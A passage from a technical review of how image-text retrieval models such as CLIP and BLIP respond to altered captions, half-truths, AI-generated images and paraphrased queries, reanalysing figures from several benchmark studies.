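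Real encoders do not add up words so simply, but the sum shows that a model needs two separate defects to fail both kinds of test. It fails on the horse and the grass if it ignores word order, and on the umbrella if some words contribute far more than others. In this sum, "gun" can outrank "umbrella" only if it contributes more, or if both contributions are so small that accidental effects of the wording decide the ranking.

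### Nouns and word order in video search

In *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations*, Schiappa and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of edit directly. They tested five models that search for the video clip described by a sentence, using 1,000 clips from MSR-VTT, a collection of short videos, and 3,305 from YouCook2, a collection of cooking videos. They altered the query and left the gallery alone. For example, their noun swap changed "a little girl does gymnastics" to "a little output does gymnastics", and their shuffle changed it to "a girl gymnastics does little".

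Swapping nouns lowered recall more noticeably, while the models were highly robust to shuffled words. Inserting "not" into a sentence had little effect on most models, and swapping the gender of the people in it lowered recall only slightly. Schiappa and colleagues conclude that the models may attend mostly to objects. The video results fit this reading, since edits to the timing of the MSR-VTT clips, such as scrambling or freezing frames, left recall at 88 to 103 percent of its original level on average. The contrast between nouns and word order appears only in their plots of individual edits, because their averages pool noun swaps with synonym swaps, and shuffling with the removal of first and last words.

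These results agree with the bag-of-words account. Replacing an ordinary noun can make a model miss the right clip, whereas RoCOCO's captions are confusing partly because Park and colleagues picked the noun that matters least. The two tests also reward different behaviour. In RoCOCO, a model should lower the caption's score when the noun changes. In the video test, the original clip still counts as the only correct answer after the edit, so a model that reacts strongly to the new noun may be penalised. For example, after a gender swap, a clip of a boy doing gymnastics would match the caption better than the labelled clip of a girl.

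### Does the number of details matter?

The word "umbrella" may have little influence because the caption mentions many other things. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a more detailed caption could be harder for a model. The model may recognise each detail but fail to combine them, or it may get worse at recognising the details themselves.

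They started from 5,000 images of Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. From these labels they generated captions with up to 12 details, and for each detail a false copy of the caption with only that detail changed. For example, a dark brown sofa in a living room might become a dark brown chair. They also split every caption into short sentences with one detail each and made the same changes there. A model passes the full version if the true caption scores above all N false copies, where N is the number of details. It passes the split version if it gets all N short comparisons right. The difference is what Gandhi and colleagues call the compositional integration gap:

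Δ = R@1 (split) − R@1 (full)

For captions with objects, attributes and relations, six of the seven models have positive gaps, from 0.8 percentage points for OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, to 5.3 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a much larger recent model. OpenCLIP's gap is 17.6 points for captions with only objects and relations. The seventh model, CE-CLIP, which was specially trained on hard negatives, has negative gaps throughout, including −5.7 points for captions with all three types of detail and −20.3 for those with only objects and attributes. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that combining details hurts performance but accounts for only part of the failures.

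The gap is hard to interpret because one version is easier to pass by luck than the other. With five details, a model that guesses at random ranks the true caption above all five false ones one time in six, but wins all five separate comparisons only one time in 32. Guessing alone would therefore produce a Δ of about −14 points. Positive gaps probably understate how much accuracy drops when details are combined, and some of CE-CLIP's apparent advantage on full captions may be luck.

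In a second analysis, Gandhi and colleagues gave every true caption four false copies, all with changes of the same type, and estimated how R@1 depends on the number of objects (n_O), attributes (n_A) and relations (n_R):

R@1 = β_O n_O + β_A n_A + β_R n_R + α

Each β is the change in R@1 for one more detail of that type. In captions with all three types of detail (objects, attributes and relations), an extra object lowered the models' success at spotting a wrong object by 1.8 to 3.6 points, and an extra attribute lowered their success at spotting a wrong attribute by 2.6 to 4.1 points. Details of another type mostly helped or made no clear difference. For example, an extra attribute raised success at spotting a wrong object by about a point. The main exception is that more relations went with worse results on attributes for six of the seven models, although the effect was statistically significant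 only for Qwen3.

This is evidence against simple dilution, in which every extra word would reduce the weight of all the others. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a model may have limited capacity for several items of the same type, so that objects compete with objects and attributes with attributes. Some of the effect could also come from the design of their test. If a caption names one object, all four false copies change that object, and a model that has recognised it will probably reject them all. If the caption names four objects, each copy can change a different one, and the model can fail by not recognising just one of them. A model that recognised each object 80 percent of the time, whatever else the caption mentioned, would pass about 80 percent of the tests with one object and 41 percent of those with four.

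### Missing from the vectors, or lost in the comparison?

A dual encoder may give a true and a false caption similar scores because the detail that distinguishes them is missing from its vectors. The detail may also be present in both the image and text vectors, but in a form that cosine similarity does not capture. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leaned towards the first explanation, suspecting that CLIP's text encoder fails to represent word order, partly because image generators that use it often get the relations in a description wrong.

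*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) supports the second possibility for the pairing of attributes with objects. It trains linear classifiers to predict, from a single image or text vector, which attribute belongs to which object. The classifiers succeed with both kinds of vector, so each encoder represents the pairing, but the two encoders represent it along different directions. The weights of the image and text classifiers have a cosine similarity of only 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09 on three sets of synthetic scenes.

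The cosine can miss information that both vectors contain, as an invented example shows. Suppose an image of a red cube and a blue ball has the vector (1, 0.2, 0), where the second number encodes which object is red and would be −0.2 if the colours were swapped. The text encoder puts the same information in the third number, so the true caption is (1, 0, 0.2) and the caption with swapped colours is (1, 0, −0.2). The dot product multiplies only numbers in the same position, so the colour information doesn't affect the score, and both captions get a cosine of 0.96. If the third number of each text vector is moved to second place, the true caption scores 1.00 and the false one 0.92.

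The 2025 paper applies the same kind of repair to CLIP, with a matrix A that transforms every text vector before the comparison:

s(x, t) = (v · Au) / (‖v‖ ‖Au‖)

The linear step leaves the encoders unchanged. After it, the classifiers' weights for images and text become more similar, and the model matches attributes to objects better on both synthetic and real-world benchmarks. The paper's explanation, which resembles that of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, is that CLIP's training objective does not depend on which attribute goes with which object, so training does not push the two encoders to represent these pairings in the same way.

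This result doesn't carry over directly to the umbrella and the gun, where the caption names a different object instead of pairing details differently. There, a low EI means that the noun has only a small effect on the caption's vector, but a linear classifier might well still recover "umbrella" from that vector. Gandhi and colleagues also leave open whether their own results stem from the encoders, the match between them, or both.

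Park and colleagues probably let the joint network decide the final ranking for BLIP and ALBEF. If so, a mismatch between two sets of vectors also cannot fully explain these models' errors. Fine-tuned BLIP ViT-B still lost 28 percent of its R@1 to Same-concept captions, and ALBEF lost 21 percent. During training, the joint network also seldom has to reject a caption with only one wrong word.

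## When does wrong or artificial content raise the score?

Most of the errors described so far are consistent with a model whose score hardly changes when a caption does. BLIP's heavy losses to random words were a hint that an edit can also raise a caption's score, but a gallery test combines many comparisons into one result. Comparing two descriptions of one image gives a clearer result, because guessing would be right exactly 50 percent of the time.

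### Adding one wrong detail

Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, made such comparisons. They start from a short description that is true of the image, called the anchor, and add one wrong detail, which turns it into a half-truth. If a photograph shows a dog that is not on a skateboard, "a dog" is correct and "a dog on a skateboard" is wrong, so adding the skateboard should lower the score. Half-truth accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it does:

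accuracy = (comparisons with s(I, A) > s(I, A⁻)) / (all comparisons)

Here, I is the image, A is the anchor, and A⁻ is the half-truth. An accuracy well below 50 percent means the wrong detail raises the score more often than it lowers it.

A language model, Qwen3-8B, writes the wrong details, called foils. It extracts noun phrases, such as "brown horse", and relations, such as "person riding horse", from an MS-COCO caption, then changes one component of each. The brown horse may become a white horse or a brown giraffe, and a relation may get a new verb or preposition, a different object, or its two objects in reverse order. The test uses one noun phrase as the anchor and appends a foil made from another part of the caption. Simple rules discard duplicates and near-synonyms, and forbid reversing the objects when this wouldn't change the meaning, as with "next to".

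The language model works from the caption alone, so a "wrong" detail may happen to be true. If the caption mentions a brown horse, the image may also show a white one in the background. In the revised version of the paper, Kargi and colleagues add an image-based check and a manual one, and report 1,437 comparisons in three sets. Two sets use MS-COCO, one with foils by Qwen and the other with foils by Mistral, another language model. The third uses CC3M, a collection of images and captions from the web. Judging by the printed percentages, the main set, MS-COCO with Qwen's foils, has about 509 comparisons.

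On that set, CLIP prefers the anchor in 34.0 percent of cases, or about 173 times. Random guessing would pick the anchor about 255 times, and almost never fewer than 220, so this is a clear preference for the edited item by this report's definition. CLIP prefers the anchor in 27.8 percent of cases when the added detail is a relation, which implies about 40 percent when it is a noun phrase.

Faulty labels probably don't explain this preference. In the first version of the paper, which had 25,606 comparisons without the image-based and manual checks, CLIP's accuracy was 40.6 percent. Its accuracy fell once the checks were added, but it should have risen if CLIP had often lost credit for additions that were true. The mix of additions may also have changed, though. Not every model shows the preference. In the first version, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, two later dual encoders with a different training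 loss, reached 45.7 and 54.6 percent. The figures also depend on which language model writes the foils. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on captions with shuffled words, rejects 45.5 percent of Qwen's false relations but only 33.2 percent of Mistral's.

### What the wrong detail gets right

A half-truth is false and has more detail than its anchor. To separate the effects of these two differences, the first version of the paper also compares each half-truth with a true addition A⁺, which comes from the same caption and has the same form. The table gives CLIP's results for five kinds of wrong addition.

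| Wrong addition | Anchor beats half-truth | True addition beats half-truth |
|---|---|---|
| Object from an unrelated image | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| Wrong object | 41.3% | 83.5% |
| Right object, wrong attribute | 27.1% | 71.7% |
| Right relation, objects swapped | 24.2% | 69.4% |
| Right objects, wrong relation | 21.0% | 68.0% |

A model indifferent to truth would score 50 percent in the last column. CLIP is well above that in every row, so a false detail does lower the score compared with a true one. The trouble is that the loss is usually smaller than the gain from saying more. Both can be written as differences:

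b = s(I, A⁺) − s(I, A)

p = s(I, A⁺) − s(I, A⁻)

s(I, A⁻) − s(I, A) = b − p

The bonus b is the increase in score from adding a true detail to a caption, and the penalty p is the reduction in score if that detail is false instead. The half-truth scores higher than the caption without the added detail whenever b is larger than p.

In the dog example, again with invented scores, a skateboard might be lying on the grass beside the dog. "A dog" scores 0.240, "a dog next to a skateboard" 0.265 and "a dog on a skateboard" 0.260. The bonus is 0.025 and the penalty only 0.005, so the half-truth scores 0.020 higher than the anchor. It names two things that are in the picture and gets only their arrangement wrong. If there is no skateboard, the true addition is "a dog on a lawn", at 0.260, and "a dog on a skateboard" drops to 0.225. The penalty is now 0.035, and the half-truth scores 0.015 lower than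 the anchor.

CLIP's results follow this pattern, as the anchor wins less often when more of the addition is true. It outscores a caption that adds an object from an unrelated image nearly three times out of four, but outscores one that adds a wrong relation between two visible objects only one time in five. This may be the main reason relations look so much harder than objects in the test. In the first version, an added relation also repeats the anchor, as in "dog and dog on skateboard", and naming the dog twice may help raise the half-truth's score.

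With a wrong relation, the half-truth scores higher than the anchor in 79 percent of cases and lower than the true addition in 68 percent. If the two columns cover the same cases, the true addition scores highest and the anchor lowest in at least 47 percent of them. Half-truths therefore beat the anchor mostly because CLIP scores fuller descriptions higher and lowers the score too little for a mistake, and nothing in these results suggests that the mistake itself raises the score.

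The two comparisons can come apart sharply. CE-CLIP, the model trained on hard negatives that did unusually well on long captions, ranks the true relation above the wrong one in 83.3 percent of cases, against 68.0 for CLIP. Yet it ranks the anchor above the wrong relation in only 21.3 percent, almost exactly CLIP's figure. (CS-CLIP, the model that Kargi and colleagues trained to reject wrong details, reaches 76.4 percent on the revised test overall.)

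RoCOCO is closer to the second comparison because its altered captions are as long as the originals, so the bonus for length largely cancels. Half-truths therefore can't explain why BLIP loses more recall to random words than to words from the same concept group.

### Fuller, or just more like a caption?

The contrastive training objective accounts for part of the bonus for true detail. In an ideal CLIP-style model, the score multiplied by the learned factor would equal, up to a constant, the logarithm of how many times more often the caption and image occur together than they would by chance. If "a dog" fits one image in 50, "a dog next to a skateboard" fits one in 20,000, and people write each caption equally often for every image it fits, then the ratios for a picture that fits both are 50 and 20,000. The second is 400 times larger, and the logarithm of 400 is about 6, so with the factor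 at 100, the more specific caption should score 0.06 higher. Ranking a specific true caption above a vague one is therefore not an error. In the ideal model, though, a wrong detail would lower the score by far more than this, since hardly anyone writes "a dog on a skateboard" under a picture of a dog on a lawn.

The bonus may instead come from familiarity. Two-word descriptions are unusual in the training data, and the model may score a text higher when it resembles the captions it was trained on. Very long captions could help distinguish the two explanations. If the bonus comes from information, a long, accurate description should score highest, but if it comes from familiarity, the score should fall again once the text is longer than a typical caption.

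Xu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, tested texts shorter and longer than ordinary captions. For each MS-COCO image, they used four kinds of correct text: its ordinary captions, a prompt with one label ("a photo of a dog"), a prompt listing all the labels, and a much longer description from Localized Narratives. The wrong texts included captions of random images and "poisoned" captions, which are true captions with one noun replaced by the name of an object missing from the image. For each image, the models ranked the correct texts of one kind against 100 wrong texts of one kind.

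The measure is mean average precision, which is 100 when every correct text ranks above every wrong one. These results are for the smaller of two CLIP models.

| Correct text | Against random captions | Against poisoned captions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captions | 94.8 | 28.1 |
| Long narratives | 81.3 | 13.6 |
| Prompt with all labels | 74.4 | 7.2 |
| Prompt with one label | 55.7 | 4.5 |

The last row shows the half-truth problem in another form. Ranking one correct text at random among 100 wrong ones would give an average precision of about 5.1, so CLIP ranks the true one-label prompt slightly worse than chance against captions that contain a plain error. In plots of the raw scores, poisoned captions also score about as high as true ones, and one-label prompts score lower than both. But the plots understate how well CLIP separates true captions from poisoned ones, because they pool the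 scores of all images. Within a single image, ranking five true captions at random among 100 poisoned ones would give an average precision of about 9, and CLIP reaches 28.1.

The long narratives are correct and contain more information than the ordinary captions, yet they score lower. This is evidence against information being the only source of the bonus, and evidence for familiarity. The narratives differ from captions in style as well as length, because they are transcripts of people speaking while looking at the images. But that difference also fits the familiarity explanation, since the style is unfamiliar too.

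Results from models with other training data support the same reading. UniCL learned partly from ImageNet-21K, a collection of images with class labels, and it scores 82.5 on one-label prompts against random captions, compared with 55.7 for the smaller CLIP. Listing all the labels raises CLIP's score by almost 19 points but does not raise UniCL's. The two models could differ for other reasons, but Xu, Zhu and colleagues also changed the training of a single model. When they fine-tuned CLIP on ordinary MS-COCO captions, its results against poisoned captions fell for both short prompts and long narratives. When they included label prompts as correct texts and poisoned captions as wrong ones, the result for one-label prompts rose from 4.5 to 29.1. Results for long narratives, which this training did not include, fell slightly against random captions.

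Processing image and text jointly does not remove the problem. After fine-tuning on MS-COCO, BLIP scores 4.0 on one-label prompts against poisoned captions with its separate encoders and 3.0 with its joint network. On ordinary captions against poisoned ones, the joint network scores 38.6, much worse than the separate encoders' 56.4.

Half-truth accuracy is therefore a limited guide to search performance. Most captions in an MS-COCO gallery are of similar length, so the model rarely has to rank a two-word anchor against a much longer text. The bonus matters more in a collection that mixes tags, short titles and full sentences, because a flawed sentence can then score higher than an accurate tag. It also matters mainly when the model ranks texts. In text-to-image retrieval, the model scores every image against the same query, and anything the wording adds equally to all the scores leaves the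 order unchanged.

### Photographs and generated images

Some images may also score too high for reasons unrelated to the query. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found that many retrieval models rank AI-generated images above photographs with similar content.

The comparison required pairs of real and generated images with content as similar as possible. For each photograph in Flickr30K and MS-COCO, GPT-3.5 merged the five captions into one fuller description. Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, produced several images from that description, and an OpenCLIP encoder picked the one most similar to the photograph. The average cosine similarity between the vectors for the photograph and the chosen image was 0.65, compared with 0.53 when the generator worked from a single caption without selection.

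Five people then judged whether a photograph or a generated image fitted a caption better. On Flickr30K they chose the photograph in 46 percent of cases and the generated image in 14 percent, and saw no difference in the other 40 percent. The figures for MS-COCO are almost the same. The team also searched collections that held only photographs or only generated images. ALIGN and BEIT-3, two large pretrained models, did slightly worse on the generated ones. The generated images therefore don't seem to have scored higher because they fitted the captions better.

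For the main test, the team put both versions of every image into one gallery and searched it with the original captions. The table gives the share of queries for which each version ranked first.

| Model | Flickr30K, photograph | Flickr30K, generated | MS-COCO, photograph | MS-COCO, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSE∞ | 26.4% | 32.0% | 19.3% | 22.1% |
| NAAF | 21.9% | 27.8% | 17.3% | 17.5% |
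| ViLT | 28.6% | 32.7% | 26.6% | 29.9% |
| ALIGN | 35.8% | 41.6% | 30.7% | 34.8% |
| BEIT-3 | 39.8% | 39.8% | 34.9% | 34.6% |
| FLAVA | 8.9% | 61.3% | 20.5% | 44.1% |

The size of the bias varies widely between models. When FLAVA retrieves either version on Flickr30K, it ranks the generated one first 87 percent of the time. The share is between 53 and 55 percent for VSE∞, ViLT and ALIGN on both Flickr30K and MS-COCO, and 50 percent for BEIT-3. NAAF is biased on Flickr30K but barely on MS-COCO. The biased models include both dual encoders and models that process image and text jointly, so the model's design is not the deciding factor.

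When the human judges saw a difference, they chose the photograph more than three times out of four. A model that agreed with them would therefore favour photographs rather than split evenly between photographs and generated images. By that standard, even BEIT-3 ranks generated images too high.

The way the pairs were made could account for part of a small bias. The generator drew each picture from the same captions that later served as queries, so its pictures may show little beyond what the captions mention, while a photograph also shows things the captions leave out. The human judgements and the separate searches are evidence against a large effect of this kind. It could hardly explain FLAVA's result, but it is harder to rule out as an explanation for a lead of five points.

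The generator draws each image from scratch, so the objects, their positions, the light and the background can all differ from the photograph. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether a pasted patch or a single changed object would affect the score. It also doesn't show that models favor wrong content, because most of the generated images fit their captions. It does support the narrower claim that the score can depend on how a picture was made as well as on what it shows. But being artificial doesn't always raise the score. In RoCOCO, heavier blending and larger patches generally make mixed images less likely to win, so the marks left by mixing seem to lower the score.

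### A shared direction in the image vectors

Xu, Deng and colleagues trace the bias to extra information that the image encoder adds to the vector of a generated image. They compare this information to an invisible watermark that is much the same in all generated images and raises the score.

To find it, they trained a second version of VSE∞ with an added loss that penalises the model whenever a generated image scores higher than its photograph. Let r be the vector of a generated image in the original model and r′ its vector in the corrected one. The difference d = r − r′ is what the correction removed. In a two-dimensional plot, the image vectors are scattered while the difference vectors cluster, which suggests that the correction removed roughly the same thing from very different pictures.

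The researchers then added such differences to the vectors of real photographs in the original model. On Flickr30K, the result at rank 1 had been 10 percent lower for photographs than for generated images, and after the change it was 18 percent higher. Both percentages are relative to the average of the two results.

This is weaker support than it seems, because the outcome is partly built in. With t as the caption's vector and v as the photograph's, the new score is

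t · (v + d) = t · v + t · d

The corrective training lowers the scores of generated images, so t · r′ is usually smaller than t · r, and t · d is usually positive. Adding d to almost any other candidate for the same caption will then raise its score. The clustering is more informative, because the added loss doesn't require the correction to be similar for all images. But it doesn't show what the shared direction represents. The direction could be a trace of the generator that people can't see, or something visible that the relevance judgements didn't cover, such as tidy composition or smooth surfaces. Testing photographs retouched to look generated, or pictures from a different generator, would help distinguish these possibilities.

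### Training on generated images

The bias also grows as the share of generated images in the training data rises. Xu, Deng and colleagues replaced a rising share of the photographs in Flickr30K's training set with generated counterparts, kept the total number of images fixed, and trained VSE∞ from scratch on each mixture. As the share rose, the model ranked generated images higher on both Flickr30K and MS-COCO, and became worse at finding real photographs.

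They warn of a vicious cycle in which search engines favour generated images, these images spread, developers collect them as training data, and the next models favour them more. The experiment tests only one step, the effect of training data on bias. Its result would be expected with almost any kind of picture, since a model usually does better on images like those it was trained on. The other steps depend on how people use search results and how developers filter their data, which the experiment doesn't cover. The researchers also chose the share of generated images themselves, so it remains unknown whether such a cycle would occur, or how quickly.

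## Do models overreact to edits that keep the meaning?

A test with only wrong captions rewards a model for lowering the score of any caption that looks edited. Such a model would reject the caption about the woman with the red gun, but it might also show oversensitivity by rejecting a correct caption that says "parasol" instead of "umbrella".

### Adding a correct rewording

In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested whether models overreact to edits that keep the meaning. They added correct rewordings, called hard positives, to two existing collections of false captions. VL-Checklist makes false captions by replacing a word or phrase, so that "cutting board next to pan" becomes "cutting board far from pan". For 14 relations and 24 attributes, they chose a replacement that keeps the meaning, such as "cutting board near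 pan", which gave 27,443 cases. ARO's attribution test contains false captions such as "the open cat and the crouched door". Its hard positives only reverse the order of the true caption, in this case to "the open door and the crouched cat".

Each image I now has an original caption C, a false caption Cₙ and a reworded caption Cₚ. A model passes if both correct captions beat the false one:

s(I, C) > s(I, Cₙ) and s(I, Cₚ) > s(I, Cₙ)

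The two correct captions don't have to get the same score, because near-synonyms can fit a picture slightly differently. A case counts as brittle if only one correct caption ranks above the false one. Two experts ranked the captions for 100 replacement cases and 100 reordering cases. They passed 97 percent of the replacements and all of the reorderings, and none of their rankings were brittle.

When the reworded caption is added to the test, CLIP's accuracy falls by 14.9 points on replacements and 10.9 on reorderings. A model that guesses would lose 16.7 points, because it would pass half the cases with two captions and a third with three, so CLIP's losses alone are not evidence of overreaction.

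A more informative measure is how often each correct caption, taken separately, scores higher than the false one. Kamath and colleagues do not give this figure for the reworded caption, but it follows from the figures they do give, since the two separate success rates add up to twice the "both" share plus the "only one" share. The table covers the replacement set. NegCLIP, SVLC and DAC-LLM are versions of CLIP trained further on false captions.

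| Model | Original beats false | Reworded beats false | Both do | Only one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62% | 55% | 47% | 23% |
| NegCLIP | 69% | 57% | 52% | 22% |
| SVLC | 77% | 52% | 45% | 40% |
| DAC-LLM | 88% | 50% | 49% | 40% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |

On the usual test, DAC-LLM is far better than CLIP at rejecting false captions, but only when the true caption keeps its original wording. When a synonym replaces one word of the true caption, DAC-LLM does no better than chance, and slightly worse than CLIP did before the extra training.

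By the same calculation, however, reordered captions beat the false ones about as often as the originals do, in 60 percent of cases for CLIP and 72 percent for DAC-LLM. So these models do not seem to penalise reordering itself. Their scores drop on this set because they have to win two comparisons instead of one. Kamath and colleagues conclude that training on false captions makes models more brittle in almost all cases, but in their own figures brittleness rises in 10 of the 14 comparisons with CLIP and falls in the other four.

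### Passing by penalising every edit

A model can learn to pass a test with false captions without learning what the changed words mean. Every edited caption it sees in this kind of training is wrong, so, as Kamath and colleagues point out, it only needs to detect that a caption has been edited and give that caption a lower score.

Suppose, with invented scores, that "cutting board next to pan" scores 0.240 for its photograph, "far from" 0.242 and "near" 0.238. The model ranks the false caption first and fails. Now suppose that training teaches it to subtract 0.030 from any caption that looks edited:

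| Caption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| cutting board next to pan (original) | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| cutting board far from pan (false) | 0.242 | 0.212 |
| cutting board near pan (reworded) | 0.238 | 0.208 |

The original caption now scores well above the false one, so the model passes the usual test without having learned anything about distance. The caption with "near" still scores 0.004 below the one with "far from", because both scores fell by the same amount.

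A penalty of this kind should raise the original caption's success rate and leave the reworded caption's unchanged. DAC-LLM comes close to this pattern: the original's rate rises from 62 to 88 percent, while the reworded caption's falls from 55 to 50 percent. Its average scores also fit, since a false replacement lowers them by 0.026 and a correct one by 0.029, compared with 0.008 and 0.005 for CLIP. In one example where the grass is brown, a model trained on false captions gives "brown grass" 0.152, but scores the false "blue grass" (0.143) above the correct rewording, "chestnut grass" (0.134).

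Part of the penalty may be for rare words. About four in five of the attribute cases replace a common colour word with a rarer one, such as ivory for white, ebony for black or sapphire for blue, while the false captions mostly use plain colours. Phrases like "ebony socks" are rare, and the evidence on short and long texts suggested that familiar wording scores higher. Some of the replacements are also loose, since a cloud above a hill is not quite "on top of" it. But rare words can't fully explain the penalty, because the most common relation edits use ordinary words, such as "within" for "in" and "in" for "wearing". On relations, DAC-LLM's reworded captions still score higher than the false ones in only about 53 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent on attributes.

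### Training on harmless edits as well

If models overreact because every edited caption they see in training is false, adding edits that keep the meaning could help. Kamath and colleagues had a language model, Llama 2, reword MS-COCO captions by substituting a synonym or swapping the items on either side of an "and". They added one reworded and one false version for each of 591,753 captions, then fine-tuned CLIP with a separate loss for each kind of edit. For comparison, they also trained a CLIP model without the reworded captions.

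On replacements, the rewordings raise the share of cases where both correct captions beat the false one from 55.7 to 58.0 percent, and lower brittleness from about 22.5 to 16.9 percent. (Kamath and colleagues print 21.0 for brittleness without the rewordings, but their separate results for relations and attributes average 22.5.) The gains are smaller on reorderings, where the share of cases in which both correct captions win rises from 60.5 to 61.1 percent and brittleness falls from 25.1 to 22.9 percent. However, the rewordings also reduce how often the original caption alone beats the false one on replacements, from 73.9 to 69.0 percent of cases.

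The intended change is clearer in the average scores. After this training, a false replacement lowers the score by 0.012 and a correct one by only 0.001. The scores also stay near CLIP's, which average 0.234 for original captions, whereas DAC-LLM's average 0.160. A uniform drop would not change a ranking, but it matters to anyone who uses a fixed threshold, for example to filter image-text pairs from the web.

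The benefit depends on the kind of edit. Brittleness on attributes is 12.2 percent, less than half of CLIP's 25.5. On relations it is 19.9 percent, only slightly below CLIP's 21.7. Llama 2 mostly replaces objects and seldom relations, which could explain the difference, but the results barely changed when Kamath and colleagues generated more rewordings of relations. Training only on replacements also did not help with reorderings, where brittleness was 26.5 percent, above CLIP's 21.7.

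A model with low brittleness can still rank captions badly. A version trained on rewordings without any false captions had the lowest brittleness of all on replacements, 15.8 percent, but it ranked both correct captions below the false one in about a third of cases because it had learned that edits never matter.

Freer paraphrases seem to help less than minimal edits. Kamath and colleagues even argue that training on paraphrases increases oversensitivity, based on a comparison between SVLC and a version that differs only in its extra training on paraphrases. For replacements, however, they report lower brittleness with the paraphrases (29.8 percent) than without them (39.9 percent). The version with paraphrases still passes only slightly more cases (45.0 percent, compared with 44.5), because it is also worse at ranking the original above the false caption.

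### Two correct captions in different words

Kamath and colleagues changed one or two words at a time, so all three captions had similar wording. A harder test is to reword the whole sentence. The false caption then shares more words with the original than the correct rewording does, so a model that relies on shared wording will choose the false caption.

Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, built such a test from SugarCrepe, a benchmark that pairs each true MS-COCO caption with a similar false one. For one picture, the true caption is "A tractor and two boats beside the water" and the false one is "A tractor and two boats far from the water". SugarCrepe++ adds a second true caption, "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water". A language model, Mistral 7B, wrote the new captions, a second instance of it checked them, and two experts corrected the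 remaining errors. The test has 4,757 cases. As in the hard-positive study, a model passes a case only if both correct captions score higher than the false one.

Models did best when the false caption named a different object. They did worse when it changed a relation, and most scored very low when it swapped two objects or attributes. On most parts of the test, the best model scored 10 to 50 points below people. Dumpala and colleagues also found that models that did well on other tests of this kind did not always do well on SugarCrepe++.

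*No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tests many models on both benchmarks, which makes the difference easy to see. The table gives the percentage of cases passed.

| Model | Replaced, SugarCrepe | Replaced, SugarCrepe++ | Swapped, SugarCrepe | Swapped, SugarCrepe++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 62.7 | 45.7 |
| NegCLIP | 85.0 | 69.1 | 75.3 | 53.4 |
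| CE-CLIP | 87.0 | 56.5 | 74.9 | 34.3 |
| DAC-LLM | 89.5 | 53.7 | 74.6 | 32.2 |
| SigLIP | 84.1 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 48.0 |
| C²LIP | 88.3 | 79.7 | 73.1 | 55.2 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

DAC-LLM has the best result on replacements with one correct caption and the worst with two. Its 36-point drop is close to the 39 points it lost in the hard-positive study, though the two studies used different captions and rewording methods. CE-CLIP shows the same pattern, and both models perform at chance level on swaps. This casts doubt on some of CE-CLIP's other good results, such as its success at telling true relations from false ones, because those tests did not reword the true caption.

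Training on false captions doesn't always have this effect. NegCLIP stays level with CLIP on replacements and gains almost eight points on swaps. Pham and colleagues' model, C²LIP, improves on its starting point, SigLIP, in all four columns without any false captions. It is trained to match short phrases from real captions, such as "a red couch", with the image. SigLIP gained little or nothing on SugarCrepe++ from ordinary training on the same data, so the data alone don't explain the improvement.

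### Edited queries in video search

In these tests, the models choose between two or three captions. In a search engine, oversensitivity shows up instead as different results for two wordings of the same request.

Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, tested how seven CLIP-style models respond to edited queries. They used 190 queries from the video-search evaluation TRECVID and about a million still frames from web videos. They edited the queries in three ways. Lexical edits changed punctuation, letter case or single characters. Syntactic edits reduced the query to its keywords or nouns, sometimes in shuffled order. Semantic edits used synonyms or paraphrased the query.

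To compare the results before and after an edit, they used rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more weight to the top of the list:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵏ⁻¹ · |Aₖ ∩ Bₖ| / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

instability = 1 − RBO

Aₖ and Bₖ are the first k results for the two queries, and p is 0.99. Two identical rankings have an instability of 0, and two with nothing in common have an instability of 1. The definition of RBO used here is the standard one. Tran and Rossetto's printed formula divides by k once more, which would give identical rankings an RBO of about 0.05, so it is probably a misprint. With p at 0.99, comparisons of the first ten or fewer results carry only about a tenth of the total weight, so the measure covers far more of the ranking than most people would look at.

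The abstract contains two findings that seem to conflict: syntactic and semantic edits cause the largest instabilities, while "brittleness" is concentrated in edits to punctuation and case. The two terms stand for different quantities. Instability is how much the ranking changes. Brittleness is that change relative to how far the edit moved the query's vector:

brittleness = log(instability × D / d)

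Here d is the cosine distance between the original and edited queries, and D is the average distance between different queries. Suppose that D is 0.5, and that a paraphrase has a distance of 0.2 and an instability of 0.7, while a full stop has a distance of 0.01 and an instability of 0.2. The paraphrase changes the results much more, but its brittleness is log 1.75, or about 0.6, and that of the full stop is log 10, or about 2.3. (All these numbers are invented.)

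For anyone searching, instability is the more relevant figure. Paraphrases and synonyms left very little overlap between the results for the original and edited queries, and cutting a query down to its keywords or nouns also changed the results considerably. Shuffling those keywords made less difference than cutting the query, which is consistent with the bag-of-words account. Lexical edits changed the results least, though even a full stop at the end of a query changed them somewhat. Most of the models convert all text to one case before encoding it, so changing the case had no effect on them, and the finding about case applies only to the others.

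The finding about brittleness is weaker than it looks, because the formula can make small edits seem more brittle even if the model reacts to every edit in proportion. When two vectors are close together, their cosine distance shrinks with the square of the straight-line distance between them, so an edit that moves the query a tenth as far has a hundredth of the cosine distance. If the ranking changes in proportion to the movement, instability falls only to a tenth, and the ratio inside the logarithm becomes ten times larger. Dividing by the straight-line distance instead of the cosine distance would avoid this.

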